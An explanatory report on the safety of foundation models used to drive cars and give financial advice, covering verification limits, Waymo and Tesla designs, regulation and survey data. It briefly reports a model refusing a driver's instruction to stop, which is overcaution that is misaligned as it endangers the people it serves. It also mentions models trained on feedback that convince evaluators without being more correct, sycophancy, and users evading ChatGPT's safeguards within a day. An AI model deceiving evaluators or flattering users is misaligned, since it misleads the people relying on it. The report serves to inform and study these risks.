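# Foundation models in driving, financial advice, mental-health support and military decisions: where they are used and what is known of their safety

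## What foundation models are and why their safety is hard to guarantee

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. The term comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). Large language models, which produce text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the best-known kind; vision-language models also take images as input. Companies and governments now use foundation models to drive cars, answer questions about money and mental illness, and help military staffs choose targets and plan operations. A wrong output in any of these fields can cause someone to lose their savings, their health or their life, and nobody can yet guarantee how a model will behave.

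### How developers build them

The basic training task is to predict the next word in a stretch of text. Developers train a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units with adjustable connections, to do this. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections (the "weights") so that the correct word becomes a little more likely next time. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) gives the example of "The dog chased the", where the network predicts "tree" but the next word is "car". Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model that holds a great deal of information but is not specialised for any particular task.

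Developers next adapt the trained model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis with guidance from over 100 experts, describes two main methods. Fine-tuning continues the training on examples from one domain, such as radiology images. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that human raters or automatic checks approve of. Developers then build the model into a product with filters, web search and other tools. Often one company supplies the model and another builds the product.

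Older software in these fields started from a written description of what it had to do. An anti-lock brake controller, a missile guidance system and a loan repayment calculator each do one job, and engineers can check the code against the description. A learned component has a set of training examples in place of a written specification, according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). This was already true of narrow learned models, such as a classifier that picks out pedestrians in camera images, but developers knew what the classifier was for. Developers of a foundation model struggle to foresee who will use it and for what. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), a British study of how evaluators test these models, adds that one model's failures can spread to hundreds of applications that depend on it.

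Two common failures are hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement as fact, and sycophancy, in which it agrees with or pleases its user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. Training helps explain both, because models learn to produce plausible next words and answers that please human raters, and either can be false. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, feedback on answers made models better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often.

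### What a guarantee would be

According to the National Academies, risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, and a system is safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that setting. Safety engineers do not promise zero harm. A safety guarantee is a justified bound on how often, or under what conditions, a system will fail, and it can have one of three strengths.

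The strongest guarantee is a proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) breaks this approach into three components: a mathematical model of the world in which the system acts, a formal specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification within that model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", so the guarantee applies only where those assumptions hold. For example, a proof that a car always stops in time does not cover icy roads if the world model contains no ice.

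A statistical bound from observed use is weaker. As a simple example, Dalrymple and colleagues say that if an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That is a generous reading of the evidence, because a car that fails at exactly that rate would still complete a million miles without a failure more than a third of the time. The inference also assumes that future driving will resemble past driving. If people get used to autonomous cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, the earlier miles no longer support the claim.

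An argument from tests and procedures, which engineers call a safety case, gives the weakest assurance. Under UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, the developer must back each safety claim with evidence and reasoning, covering design decisions, hazards, tests and mitigations. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, repeats the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's point that tests alone can reveal faults but cannot show that none remain. Dalrymple and colleagues note that evaluators examined ChatGPT for months before release, and users got around its safety precautions within a day.

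Whichever form the guarantee takes, it is usually expressed as an error rate, which is failures divided by opportunities to fail, under a stated definition of failure. Interpreting an error rate also requires a comparator, the rate it is measured against. For example, the National Academies put the fatality risk of commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million sectors (single flights), so a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident. Here the failure is a fatal accident and the opportunities are flights. If the comparator were the same journeys by car, the size of the difference would depend on whether one counted trips or miles.

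Even careful work can compare error rates measured in different units. The National Academies compare the 97.0% accuracy of the best image classifier they cite with a common requirement of one error in a billion for safety-critical systems, and conclude that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap. The gap is real, but the accuracy figure is per photograph, while engineers usually state such targets per hour of operation. A system can also be more reliable than its components. If two components each fail at most once in *n* uses, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in *n*² uses. This is the reason for adding radar and lidar (laser ranging) to cameras. It is a much weaker reason for having one language model check another, because models with similar training may fail on the same inputs.

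### Why nobody can prove a foundation model safe

Proving that ordinary software meets its specification is becoming practical. Few teams used to attempt it because the proofs were so long. The operating-system kernel seL4, for example, has 8,700 lines of code and needed about 165,000 lines of proof. Language models can now write such proofs, and a conventional checker confirms them, so nobody has to trust the model. Donaldson expects this kind of verification to become mainstream. The same tools cannot verify the language model itself, for four reasons.

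No one can fully specify what safe behaviour is. Whether financial advice is suitable, for example, depends on the client's debts, plans and tolerance for risk. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) accepts that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so it proves its results relative to a fixed checking program. In driving, even basic perception is hard to specify. The National Academies see no clear way to specify formally that an image contains a car. If a proof uses a simplified substitute for good behaviour, it establishes only that the system meets the substitute.

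The range of inputs is also unbounded. Users can type anything, and a driving system will eventually encounter a vehicle or obstacle that appears nowhere in its training data. The number of possible outputs is very large too. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), an answer 100 tokens long can take 10⁵⁰⁰ forms. The same prompt can also produce different answers each time. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, sampled one model's answers to one prompt at two settings of "temperature", which controls how random the choice of words is. They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. Methods exist to certify image classifiers against small changes to the pixels, but they do not scale to large networks.

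Researchers also only partly understand how foundation models work internally. A model spreads information across billions or trillions of weights, and Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. Engineers therefore cannot find the gaps by inspecting the model's internals. Foundation models do not yet have a theory comparable to the one that made bridges safer. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s, when engineers had little theory to work from, collapsed within the decade, according to Dalrymple and colleagues. A better theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

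Finally, behaviour changes with each version, and a proof covers only the version analysed. Adding one feature to seL4 took about a person-year of re-verification. Model suppliers change their products far more casually, and *Natural Synthesis* (2026) lists among its limitations that providers may update weights or safety filters without notice. Small changes can have large effects. In a study that Bengio and colleagues describe, language models fine-tuned to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or offering unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed about the same, so a supplier relying on them would have missed the change.

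Researchers can currently prove narrower claims. The method of Wadhwa and colleagues takes one prompt and explores the model's possible answers in order of probability. It adds up the probability of the answers that pass the checking program and of those that fail. The probability of the unexplored answers is the gap between the lower and upper bounds on the chance of an acceptable answer. Those bounds are certain, but they hold only for that prompt, that version of the model and that checker. By sampling many prompts, the team could also make a statistical claim about a whole class of them. Across five models and three tasks (privacy, code security and toxicity), they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in their test distribution were "risky", meaning that the chance of a violating answer exceeded a set threshold.

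A more practical approach is to check the model's actions with simpler software, without proving the model itself safe. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) covers monitors that check a system's actions against formal rules while it runs, taking milliseconds per rule. The robotaxi company Waymo has an onboard layer that checks what its driving model proposes. But a monitor can enforce only the rules that someone has written down, so the specification problem remains, though it is smaller.

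### Four roles, and who can catch a mistake

How much harm an unproven model can do depends on who can catch its errors before they take effect. In its most direct role, the model controls a machine. A vision-language-action model takes in images and text and outputs movements, such as a car's path. The industry grades driving automation from Level 0, where the human does everything, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself in all conditions. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human supervises at all times and may catch a bad manoeuvre. At Level 4, the car drives without a human under set conditions, such as within a certain area or in good weather, so it has to catch its own errors.

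A consumer who gets advice from a model decides whether to act on it, but is often poorly equipped to judge it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to cash in a pension, or whether a medication explains their low mood, usually asks because they do not know the answer, so they are badly placed to notice an error stated with confidence.

Professionals such as financial advisers and clinicians are better able than laypeople to catch a model's errors, because they can check its suggestions against their own knowledge. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, weakens this safeguard, probably most when the model is usually right.

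The last role is proposing options to a commander. Armed forces call this decision support, in which software gathers information and ranks or proposes options, and a person formally decides. According to Carchidi, the defence analyst Mary Cummings argues that generative AI should have no influence over weapons because it is too often wrong and may give different outputs for the same input. Decision support keeps a person between the model and the weapon, but how much that helps depends on whether the officer has the time and information to disagree.

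### The kinds of evidence

Without proof that these systems are safe, we have to judge them by statistics, tests and experience. Researchers can use statistical theory to calculate how many miles or conversations without a failure are needed to support a given claim. Crash records and other data from deployed systems can show how often failures happen in real use, if the comparison is fair. To find out whether using a model leaves people better or worse off, researchers need randomised trials, which assign some participants to the model and others to an alternative. Scripted tests put fixed questions or conversations to a model to check whether its answers meet a standard. War games and simulated driving let researchers observe what a model does in situations too rare or dangerous to stage. Incident investigations and lawsuits can establish how a particular failure happened, but seldom how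 common such failures are.

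## Foundation models that drive cars

Most cars driven by a foundation model still have a human at the wheel. Tesla sells a Level 2 system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Active subscriptions reached 1.74 million at the end of September 2026, two-thirds more than a year earlier, according to a Chinese news report on the company's results (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*). That figure counts customers, including those who paid once for the feature, and does not measure how much they use it.

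Far fewer cars drive with nobody at the wheel, and most of those belong to Waymo, which is part of Google's parent, Alphabet. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put the fleet at 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reported a plan to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027. The plan was described by unnamed people familiar with it, and Waymo had not confirmed it. Waymo operates in 15 US cities, according to KSL's *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*. Bloomberg estimates cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) put more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, or roughly two-thirds of the total.

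In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, about 51,000 a day. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from the same state data that nearly half the miles carried no passenger. An error rate per ride is therefore very different from an error rate per mile, since an empty car can still hit a pedestrian.

Tesla's driverless taxi service is smaller and harder to count. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports that by July the company was running cars without a driver in three cities in Texas and three in Florida, while its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had safety drivers. On 3 September it began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that the state register listed 1,107 Cybercabs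 by late November, of which riders had spotted 518. Tesla maintains its own list on that register, so an entry does not prove that a car is carrying passengers. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week in October, but that Waymo still drove seven times as many miles nationally.

In early December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had covered 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether the total includes miles with a safety driver. The driverless total was just under 2 million miles at the end of September, so it would have had to grow about 20% a week to reach 10 million without safety-driver miles. That is possible, because Tesla was reporting double-digit weekly growth. Without knowing how many of the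 miles were driverless, nobody outside the company can use the figure to calculate a failure rate for driverless cars.

### Waymo's system, step by step

Early self-driving cars ran a chain of specialised programs. One detected pedestrians, another tracked cars, another read traffic lights, and programmers decided what each would pass to the next. Waymo has replaced most of this with a few large learned models. Vanhoucke's *Foundation models For autonomous driving* explains that some of Waymo's research treats driving as a kind of language. A path is a sentence, short movements are its words, and a network much like a chatbot's predicts every road user's next movement at once.

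Waymo's researchers also tried having one model do the whole driving task. Their model, EMMA, was built on Google's Gemini and turned camera images directly into a path for the car. It handled confusing scenes well, but Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that it had weak spatial reasoning and needed too much computing power for use on the road. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes the system in its commercial cars, which combines part of this approach with faster components.

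The sensor fusion encoder does the fast perception, combining input from cameras, lidar and radar over time to pick out the objects around the car. Lidar measures their shape and distance, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain or fog. For each object the encoder also produces an embedding, a list of numbers whose meaning the network learns during training. Programmers used to choose which facts about a pedestrian to record, but a learned embedding might capture the angle of the head if that helps predict whether the person will step off the kerb.

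A slower vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Gemini and fine-tuned on its own driving data, runs alongside the encoder and interprets rare scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, the encoder finds room to pass, while the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route. These signals are only hints, because such models are too slow for real-time control and do not understand space well enough by themselves, as Waymo explains in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026).

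An outside experiment supports this. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, tested an open-source program in which a language model turns a driver's spoken request into a command for the car. They gave four models 30 commands covering motorways, junctions and parking. Some answers took under a tenth of a second, but some of the more capable models took many seconds, and a car at 100 km/h travels about 28 metres each second. One model refused an instruction to stop. The team aimed to show that such failures exist and did not estimate how common they are. The paper raises two concerns that apply well beyond this program: a carmaker that buys a general-purpose model has no control over its training data, and caution that suits a chatbot can be dangerous in a vehicle.

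In Waymo's cars, a third component, the world decoder, uses the output of the encoder and the vision-language model to predict what other road users will do and propose paths for the car. During training, Waymo compares the decoder's output with what happened in recorded drives. The error signal passes back through all the components, so the other two learn to produce output that is useful to the decoder.

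The full-size models are too large to run in a car. Waymo therefore uses distillation, in which engineers train a small "student" model to reproduce the behaviour of a large "teacher". The company says the students keep the teachers' superior performance but gives no figures comparing the two. Only the student's performance matters for a safety claim, because the student does the driving. It could lose the teacher's ability to handle rare situations.

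According to the August account, the separate onboard checking layer tests each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks any that would break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo describes the layer as an AI-based system that draws on reinforcement learning, which makes it more complex than the rule-based monitors that researchers can verify formally. Waymo does not say how much the layer detects independently of the encoder. If the encoder misses a cyclist and the layer relies on the encoder's list of objects, the layer will not block a path that hits the cyclist.

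Waymo also builds its simulator and its "critic" from the same foundation model. The critic reviews drives and flags poor ones for retraining. Waymo argues that without it, the driving model would be "grading its own homework". But because the two models share a foundation, the critic may miss the same errors as the driver, so independent evidence has to come from other sources, such as engineers' reviews and results on the road.

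### Tesla's single network

Tesla uses neither lidar nor radar, and it trains one large network to turn sensor data into controls. Its head of AI explained the design in a June 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026). The network takes in video from cameras on all sides, navigation data, sound and the car's own motion. Its essential outputs are the next steering and acceleration commands. In Elluswamy's example, seven five-megapixel cameras and 30 seconds of memory come to about two billion tokens of input for two tokens of output. With so much input, a network can easily learn to respond to false cues, for example by braking because tree branches are moving.

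The main defence is training on a very large number of examples. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that Tesla's customers generate the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, from which the company selects unusual moments for training. Elluswamy argues that the network learns human values from these examples, without anyone writing them down. For example, when a deep puddle blocks the lane, a car must either drive through it or cross briefly into an empty oncoming lane, and a programmer would struggle to write a rule for every such case.

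Copying people has limits, though, because people sometimes drive badly. Vanhoucke's slides show a traffic model, trained only on recorded driving, that moved too close to a pedestrian. After further training on preferences between its outputs, it yielded to the pedestrian. How well a driving model behaves depends on which examples its developers keep and what they reward afterwards, and Tesla has published little about either.

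Each Tesla has two computers with separate power supplies, each running a copy of the network. They check each other's output, and if one fails the other can drive. This protects against broken hardware, but much less against bad driving decisions, which both copies will tend to share.

Tesla said on its October 2025 earnings call that its robotaxis and customers' cars use largely the same software design (StatementDog, *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, 2025). A customer can brake when FSD misjudges a junction, but a Cybercab passenger can't, because the car has no brake pedal. Miles driven under supervision therefore measure how well the software and the driver perform together. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla says it will offer driverless operation in customers' own cars in 2027. For now, Tesla requires every FSD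 subscriber to supervise the software.

### Wayve, Nvidia and the Chinese carmakers

Waymo and Tesla each run their own fleets, while Wayve, a British company, wants to supply the driving model to other companies. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that Wayve adapts one large model to each vehicle instead of building a separate network for each customer. This spreads the cost, but a fault in the shared model would affect several brands. Much of Wayve's business has yet to begin. Nissan announced in April 2025 that it would use Wayve's software in its driver assistance from the 2027 financial year, and Wayve and Uber announced plans in June 2025 for driverless trials in London.

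In January 2026 the chip company Nvidia released Alpamayo, a package for developers with an open vision-language-action model, a simulator and a large set of driving data. The model takes in video, writes out a chain of reasoning about the scene and produces a path. It has about 10 billion parameters, which is large for a car's computer, and Nvidia presents it mainly as a teacher model that carmakers can distil into smaller ones. The number of cars it drives therefore can't be estimated from its downloads. The first car with Nvidia's complete driving software is the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which customers can buy with Level 2 assistance. Nvidia said at the launch that a conventional rule-based system would run beside the learned one in that car and take over when confidence was low, an arrangement closer to Waymo's than to Tesla's.

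In China, cars with vision-language-action models are already on sale to the public. Li Auto began delivering one of these models with its i8 electric car in August 2025 and extended it to owners of other models soon afterwards. The model reasons about the scene partly in language and accepts spoken requests, for example to slow down. In November 2025, XPeng presented a second-generation model that goes directly from images to movements, which saves time but removes a written trace that engineers could read. XPeng planned to send it to customers from early 2026 and to start robotaxi trials during the year. In cars sold to the public, both companies' systems are Level 2 and the driver remains responsible.

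### Can a pure end-to-end system be safe enough?

Waymo objects that in designs like Tesla's, nobody can find out why a single network turned the wheel. If the car brakes late for a child, the error may be in perception, prediction or planning, and engineers can't tell which from the raw controls. Waymo's engineers know what each of their components should do, so they can test them separately. For instance, they can check that the encoder detected everything in a scene whose contents they already know. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that a single-model design makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. Waymo also calls the step from driver assistance to driverless operation a "false summit", because a human supervisor may handle, unnoticed, situations that the software has never had to resolve.

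Elluswamy replies that dividing the system limits how good it can become, because the planner can never recover information that the perception component leaves out. One of his examples is a video in which the car ahead loses its grip on a slippery road. It first slides away from the Tesla's path, so a simple collision check would find no danger. The Tesla slows down anyway, before the other car hits a barrier and might bounce back. The video is a good example of what a large network can learn, but companies choose the videos for their own talks, and one success doesn't show how often the system fails.

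Elluswamy also denies that the network is a black box. Tesla trains it to produce extra outputs, including detected vehicles, traffic lights, road edges, a 3D reconstruction of the scene and explanations in words. When the car parks too close to another, engineers can check whether the network got the geometry wrong. Elluswamy also said that these outputs allow guarantees about performance in rare situations, but that claim is too strong. They help engineers find the cause of a failure but do not establish a maximum failure rate, and a network can correctly label a red light while its steering and speed depend on something else.

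The same doubt applies, less strongly, to Waymo. Its decoder receives learned embeddings as well as a readable list of objects, so a correct list does not prove that the decoder used it. The two designs have also moved closer together. Dragomir Anguelov, who leads research at Waymo, points out that "end-to-end" describes how developers train a system, not how many parts it has. Waymo trains its components together, end-to-end. Wayve promotes a single model, but its diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". Understanding AI suggests that the differences are smaller than either camp admits, and that Wayve and Tesla may play down the modular parts of their systems for marketing.

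The remaining differences are the extra sensors and the check on the final path, and both matter more to safety than the number of networks. A laser measurement can reveal an obstacle that cameras miss in glare, and a working check can stop a bad path whatever caused it. Tesla has not shown that its network makes the extra sensors and the check unnecessary. Waymo's record of more than 200 million driverless miles can't show whether they are needed either, because Waymo differs from Tesla in its maps, choice of roads and software. A low crash rate would be evidence that the whole operation is safe, but it wouldn't show which part was responsible.

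### What a maker must show before release

In the United States, carmakers certify for themselves that a new model meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and they do not need federal approval before selling it. The standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and none tests whether software can drive. The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, can investigate after a car goes on sale and require a recall if it finds a defect.

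The Cybercab complicates this arrangement because some of the standards assume a human driver. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 3 September 2026, the day the car entered service. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, which lack a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors. The agency sent Tesla 21 requests about the process and technical data behind its certification, and in particular how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards do not apply to such a car. At Tesla's request, the agency extended the deadline by 30 days to 30 October. Answers that fully satisfy the agency would show that the car complies with equipment rules, but not how well it drives.

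States decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads, and their rules differ a good deal. Texas began enforcing its first authorisation scheme on 28 May 2026. Under the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, a company must acknowledge a written statement that its vehicles can obey traffic law, have a recording device and insurance, and can reach a safe state if the driving system fails. It must also give the police a plan for how emergency crews should handle the cars. The application does not require a driving test or a crash rate. Authorisation is free and does not expire. EVMagz reports that Tesla was on the list of authorised operators the day the rules took effect.

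The Texas department can suspend or restrict an operator whose cars endanger the public, which it defines as having caused, or being likely to cause, serious bodily injury. It must first give the operator time to correct the problem. If the case goes to a state hearing that is not held in time, the operator automatically gets its authorisation back.

California requires more before a service starts. A company needs separate permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to test with a safety driver, to test without one and to deploy. To carry paying passengers without a driver, it also needs a permit from the Public Utilities Commission. Tesla's Bay Area service operates under a permit for ordinary chauffeured transport, so a person still sits behind the wheel.

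Unlike the US government, European countries require a maker to obtain type approval, in which a national authority examines the vehicle and its documentation before anyone can sell it. For technology that existing rules do not cover, EU law allows one country to grant a provisional approval, which others may accept or decline until the EU decides. Tesla followed this route with FSD. The Netherlands approved it first, and eight more EU countries had done so by October 2026, giving it over 100,000 users there. These approvals cover only a supervised system.

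A separate EU regulation from 2022 requires makers of driverless cars to present a safety case, and lets the authority audit it and run its own tests. Its indicative target for putting such a system on the market is one death per ten million hours of operation. At an average of 50 km/h, that is one death in 500 million kilometres, and no maker could drive that far on test tracks before launch. So the authority has to judge the maker's argument, its simulations and a limited amount of driving.

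China also requires government approval before sale, and has allowed higher levels of automation only gradually. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but may ask the human to take over, and limited them to certain roads and speeds. Since early 2025 makers have also had to file over-the-air updates to driving functions with the authorities before sending them out, which American makers don't have to do.

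## Chatbots and assistants that give financial advice

No regulator has to approve a chatbot before people ask it for advice about their pensions. OpenAI says that more than 200 million people a month use ChatGPT for financial guidance, which includes everything from budgeting to questions about investments (Cohen, 2026, *Osaic's Shannon Reid warns against sharing bank data with ChatGPT*). Most of these people type a question into an ordinary chatbot, but some now connect one to their bank accounts. Licensed advisers and banks use the same models, so clients may receive a model's suggestions without using a chatbot themselves.

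### General chatbots

An ordinary chatbot works from what the user tells it and what it can find on the web. Suppose someone asks how to invest £10,000 and does not mention a credit-card debt at 25% interest. A licensed adviser in the UK has to ask about debts before recommending an investment, but no rule requires a chatbot to. If it doesn't ask, it may suggest a fund when paying off the card would do the user more good.

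*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in consumer finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that one in five people who used AI for their finances had uploaded personal data or documents such as bank statements. Most used AI to summarise, explain or compare information and made the final decision themselves. A chatbot can still name a particular fund or share if its developer's policies allow it, and no one else checks the answer before the user moves money.

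### Chatbots connected to bank accounts

In May 2026 OpenAI gave American ChatGPT Pro subscribers a preview of a personal-finance feature. It works through Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts, and covers more than 12,000 institutions. Quartz (2026) reports that ChatGPT can read a user's balances, transactions, investments and debts, and shows their spending, subscriptions and upcoming bills on a dashboard. The feature cannot move money. Anthropic added a similar read-only connection to Claude in November.

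A chatbot with access to a user's bank data can give much more specific advice. The Paypers gives the example of which credit card to pay off first, and by how much. If a user owes $3,000 at 29% and $5,000 at 19%, putting a spare $1,000 toward the first card saves about $290 in interest over a year, compared with $190 for the second. An ordinary chatbot can state the rule of paying the highest rate first, while a connected one can calculate the savings unprompted. But bank data doesn't show whether the user expects to lose their job or owes money to a relative, so an answer full of correct figures may seem more complete than it is.

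Read-only access prevents a model from emptying an account by mistake, but it doesn't protect a user who follows bad advice, and it raises a privacy question. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT to see your bank account* calls bank records "the most intimate data category left". Shannon Reid, the president of Osaic, an American firm with over 10,000 financial advisers, told Cohen that there was "no way" she would give her bank details to an unregulated AI tool. Osaic competes with these tools for clients, though it is also experimenting with Claude for its staff. Reid accepted that not everybody needs an adviser at every point in life.

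Other products can spend money. Meta's Muse pays for online purchases by credit card after the user approves each one. In May the American broker Robinhood began offering its customers AI agents that trade and make card payments. Mills describes such products by the human's role. An "approver" authorises actions the AI has prepared, while an "observer" sets limits and watches the results. An approval step protects people only if they read what they approve. British consumers seem wary of giving up control. In a survey for the review, 36% said they would use AI that only assists them, 30% AI that acts with permission and 20% AI that acts by itself within set goals. Some financial firms are wary too. Charles Schwab's chief executive said the broker was blocking "rogue" AI agents from client accounts.

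### Assistants for advisers and banks

Morgan Stanley gave its financial advisers an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 in September 2023. It answers their questions from about 100,000 of the bank's research reports and internal documents. A later tool, Debrief, takes notes on client meetings if the client consents, and drafts a follow-up email that the adviser can edit before sending. Anthropic now sells Claude for Financial Advisors, which it launched with Schwab and several companies that supply software to advisers. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Financial Services in September 2026. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI is launching special ChatGPT tools for bankers and financial services workers*, describes it as intended for bankers and other finance staff.

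When an adviser uses one of these tools, the adviser and the firm are still responsible for what the client hears. The FCA says this also applies to AI that a firm buys from an outside supplier. A professional with legal duties is therefore there to check the model's output before it reaches the client, though automation bias can weaken that check. If a meeting summary leaves out that the client wants to retire next year, an adviser who relies on it to save time may not notice.

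### How many people use them

PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) reports a widely quoted estimate by Lloyds Banking Group that 56% of UK adults, or roughly 28 million people, had used AI for "financial questions" in the previous 12 months. Raconteur describes the same use as "financial guidance", which suggests something more serious than asking a question. The UK has about 55 million adults, and 28 million is 56% of only 50 million, so the percentage probably refers to a narrower group, such as people who are online. Lloyds has a commercial interest in how people use technology to manage their money.

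A survey of 1,000 UK adults by the research company STRAT7 had almost the same result. City AM's *Brits increasingly turning to ChatGPT for investment advice* reports that 55% had used AI platforms for financial guidance in the past year. More people, 81%, had used banks' websites, so for many the chatbot was one of several sources.

The survey for the Mills Review found much lower use. The polling company Yonder questioned 5,026 bank account holders online between 21 and 29 April 2026. Of the 92% who did at least one financial task, such as budgeting, paying bills or investing, 16% used AI to help. That is about 15% of the whole sample, roughly a quarter of the Lloyds figure. The different wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. Someone who once asked ChatGPT to explain ISAs (tax-free savings accounts) could truthfully tell Lloyds that they had used AI for a financial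 question, but might not tell Yonder that AI helps them save. Yonder's figure is therefore a better guide to how many people rely on AI to manage their money, while the Lloyds figure better reflects how many have seen its answers.

People were most likely to use AI for financial tasks where mistakes can be expensive. According to Mills, 20% of people who review their investments used AI to do so, as did 17% of those managing debt and 16% of those planning their taxes, but only 7% of those dealing with bills and subscriptions.

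The finding that about a quarter of consumers trust chatbots for financial advice comes from the same survey, in which 26% agreed that tools such as ChatGPT provide reliable financial information or advice. News reports usually omit that 36% disagreed. Among people who already used AI for their finances, 57% agreed.

Younger investors are more trusting of AI. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that 56% of respondents said they trusted AI tools, compared with 47% for television and radio and 29% for social-media influencers. Four in five of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing. The FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 through the online platform Attest on 24 July 2026. All of them owned investments or would consider buying some within a year, so they do not represent young adults in general.

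In the sample, 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information and 86% understood that they should check its sources. Yet 38% thought it was fine to base an investment decision solely on an AI tool's output. Since 86% and 38% add up to 124%, at least 24% of the sample must have thought both that they should check an AI's sources and that it was fine to rely on its output alone.

All these surveys count people, not recommendations or mistakes, so none of them can give an error rate.

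### Where advice begins in law

Financial help in the UK can be information, guidance or regulated advice. Information is factual, such as the annual charge on a fund. Guidance helps people understand their options without telling them which to choose, for example by explaining the ways to take money out of a pension. Advising someone, in the course of business, on the merits of buying, selling or keeping a particular investment is a regulated activity. A firm needs the FCA's permission to do this, and a personal recommendation must suit the client's circumstances.

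A conversation with a chatbot can move from general information to personal advice within a minute. A user might ask what an index fund is, then how people in their thirties usually invest, then whether to move their own pension into a specific fund. If the chatbot answers "yes" to the last question, the reply resembles regulated advice. The FCA says, however, that general-purpose chatbots are outside its remit, because their developers have not set them up to help consumers with financial advice or decisions. A tool that a company deploys specifically to give financial advice would probably be within the FCA's remit.

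The FCA's test therefore depends mainly on what the tool is for. The same sentence could be regulated in an investment firm's app and unregulated in ChatGPT. One practical argument for this is that a company whose product answers questions about everything cannot easily get permission for each profession it touches on. But in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (Fatchett, 2026), a financial services solicitor disputes the FCA's conclusion, while accepting that there are "genuine legal complications". The FCA's position is harder to defend for the connected chatbots, because it is difficult to argue that a product with a finance feature and a dashboard of the user's accounts was not set up to help with money.

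Under the current rules, an unregulated chatbot can also give more personal recommendations than a regulated service. Since 2026 the FCA has let authorised firms offer "targeted support", in which they recommend something to a group of customers with shared characteristics, without giving full individual advice. Mills points out that a general chatbot may base its answer on one person's prompts, data and history.

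### The Mills Review and the FCA's response

Sheldon Mills, then an executive director of the FCA, published the review on 6 July 2026 after receiving 140 written submissions. Mills judged the overall framework sound, but worried that general-purpose tools could shape people's financial decisions without clear oversight. The first of Mills's seven recommendations was that the FCA consider reviewing, within three to six months, how people use these tools and how the law applies to them. The FCA could then change its guidance, ask the government to change the law or leave things as they are.

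In the longer term, Mills wanted the FCA to consider asking for direct powers to enforce general consumer law and direct powers under the Designated Activities Regime. This regime lets the Treasury bring a specific activity under FCA rules without making every company that does it seek full authorisation.

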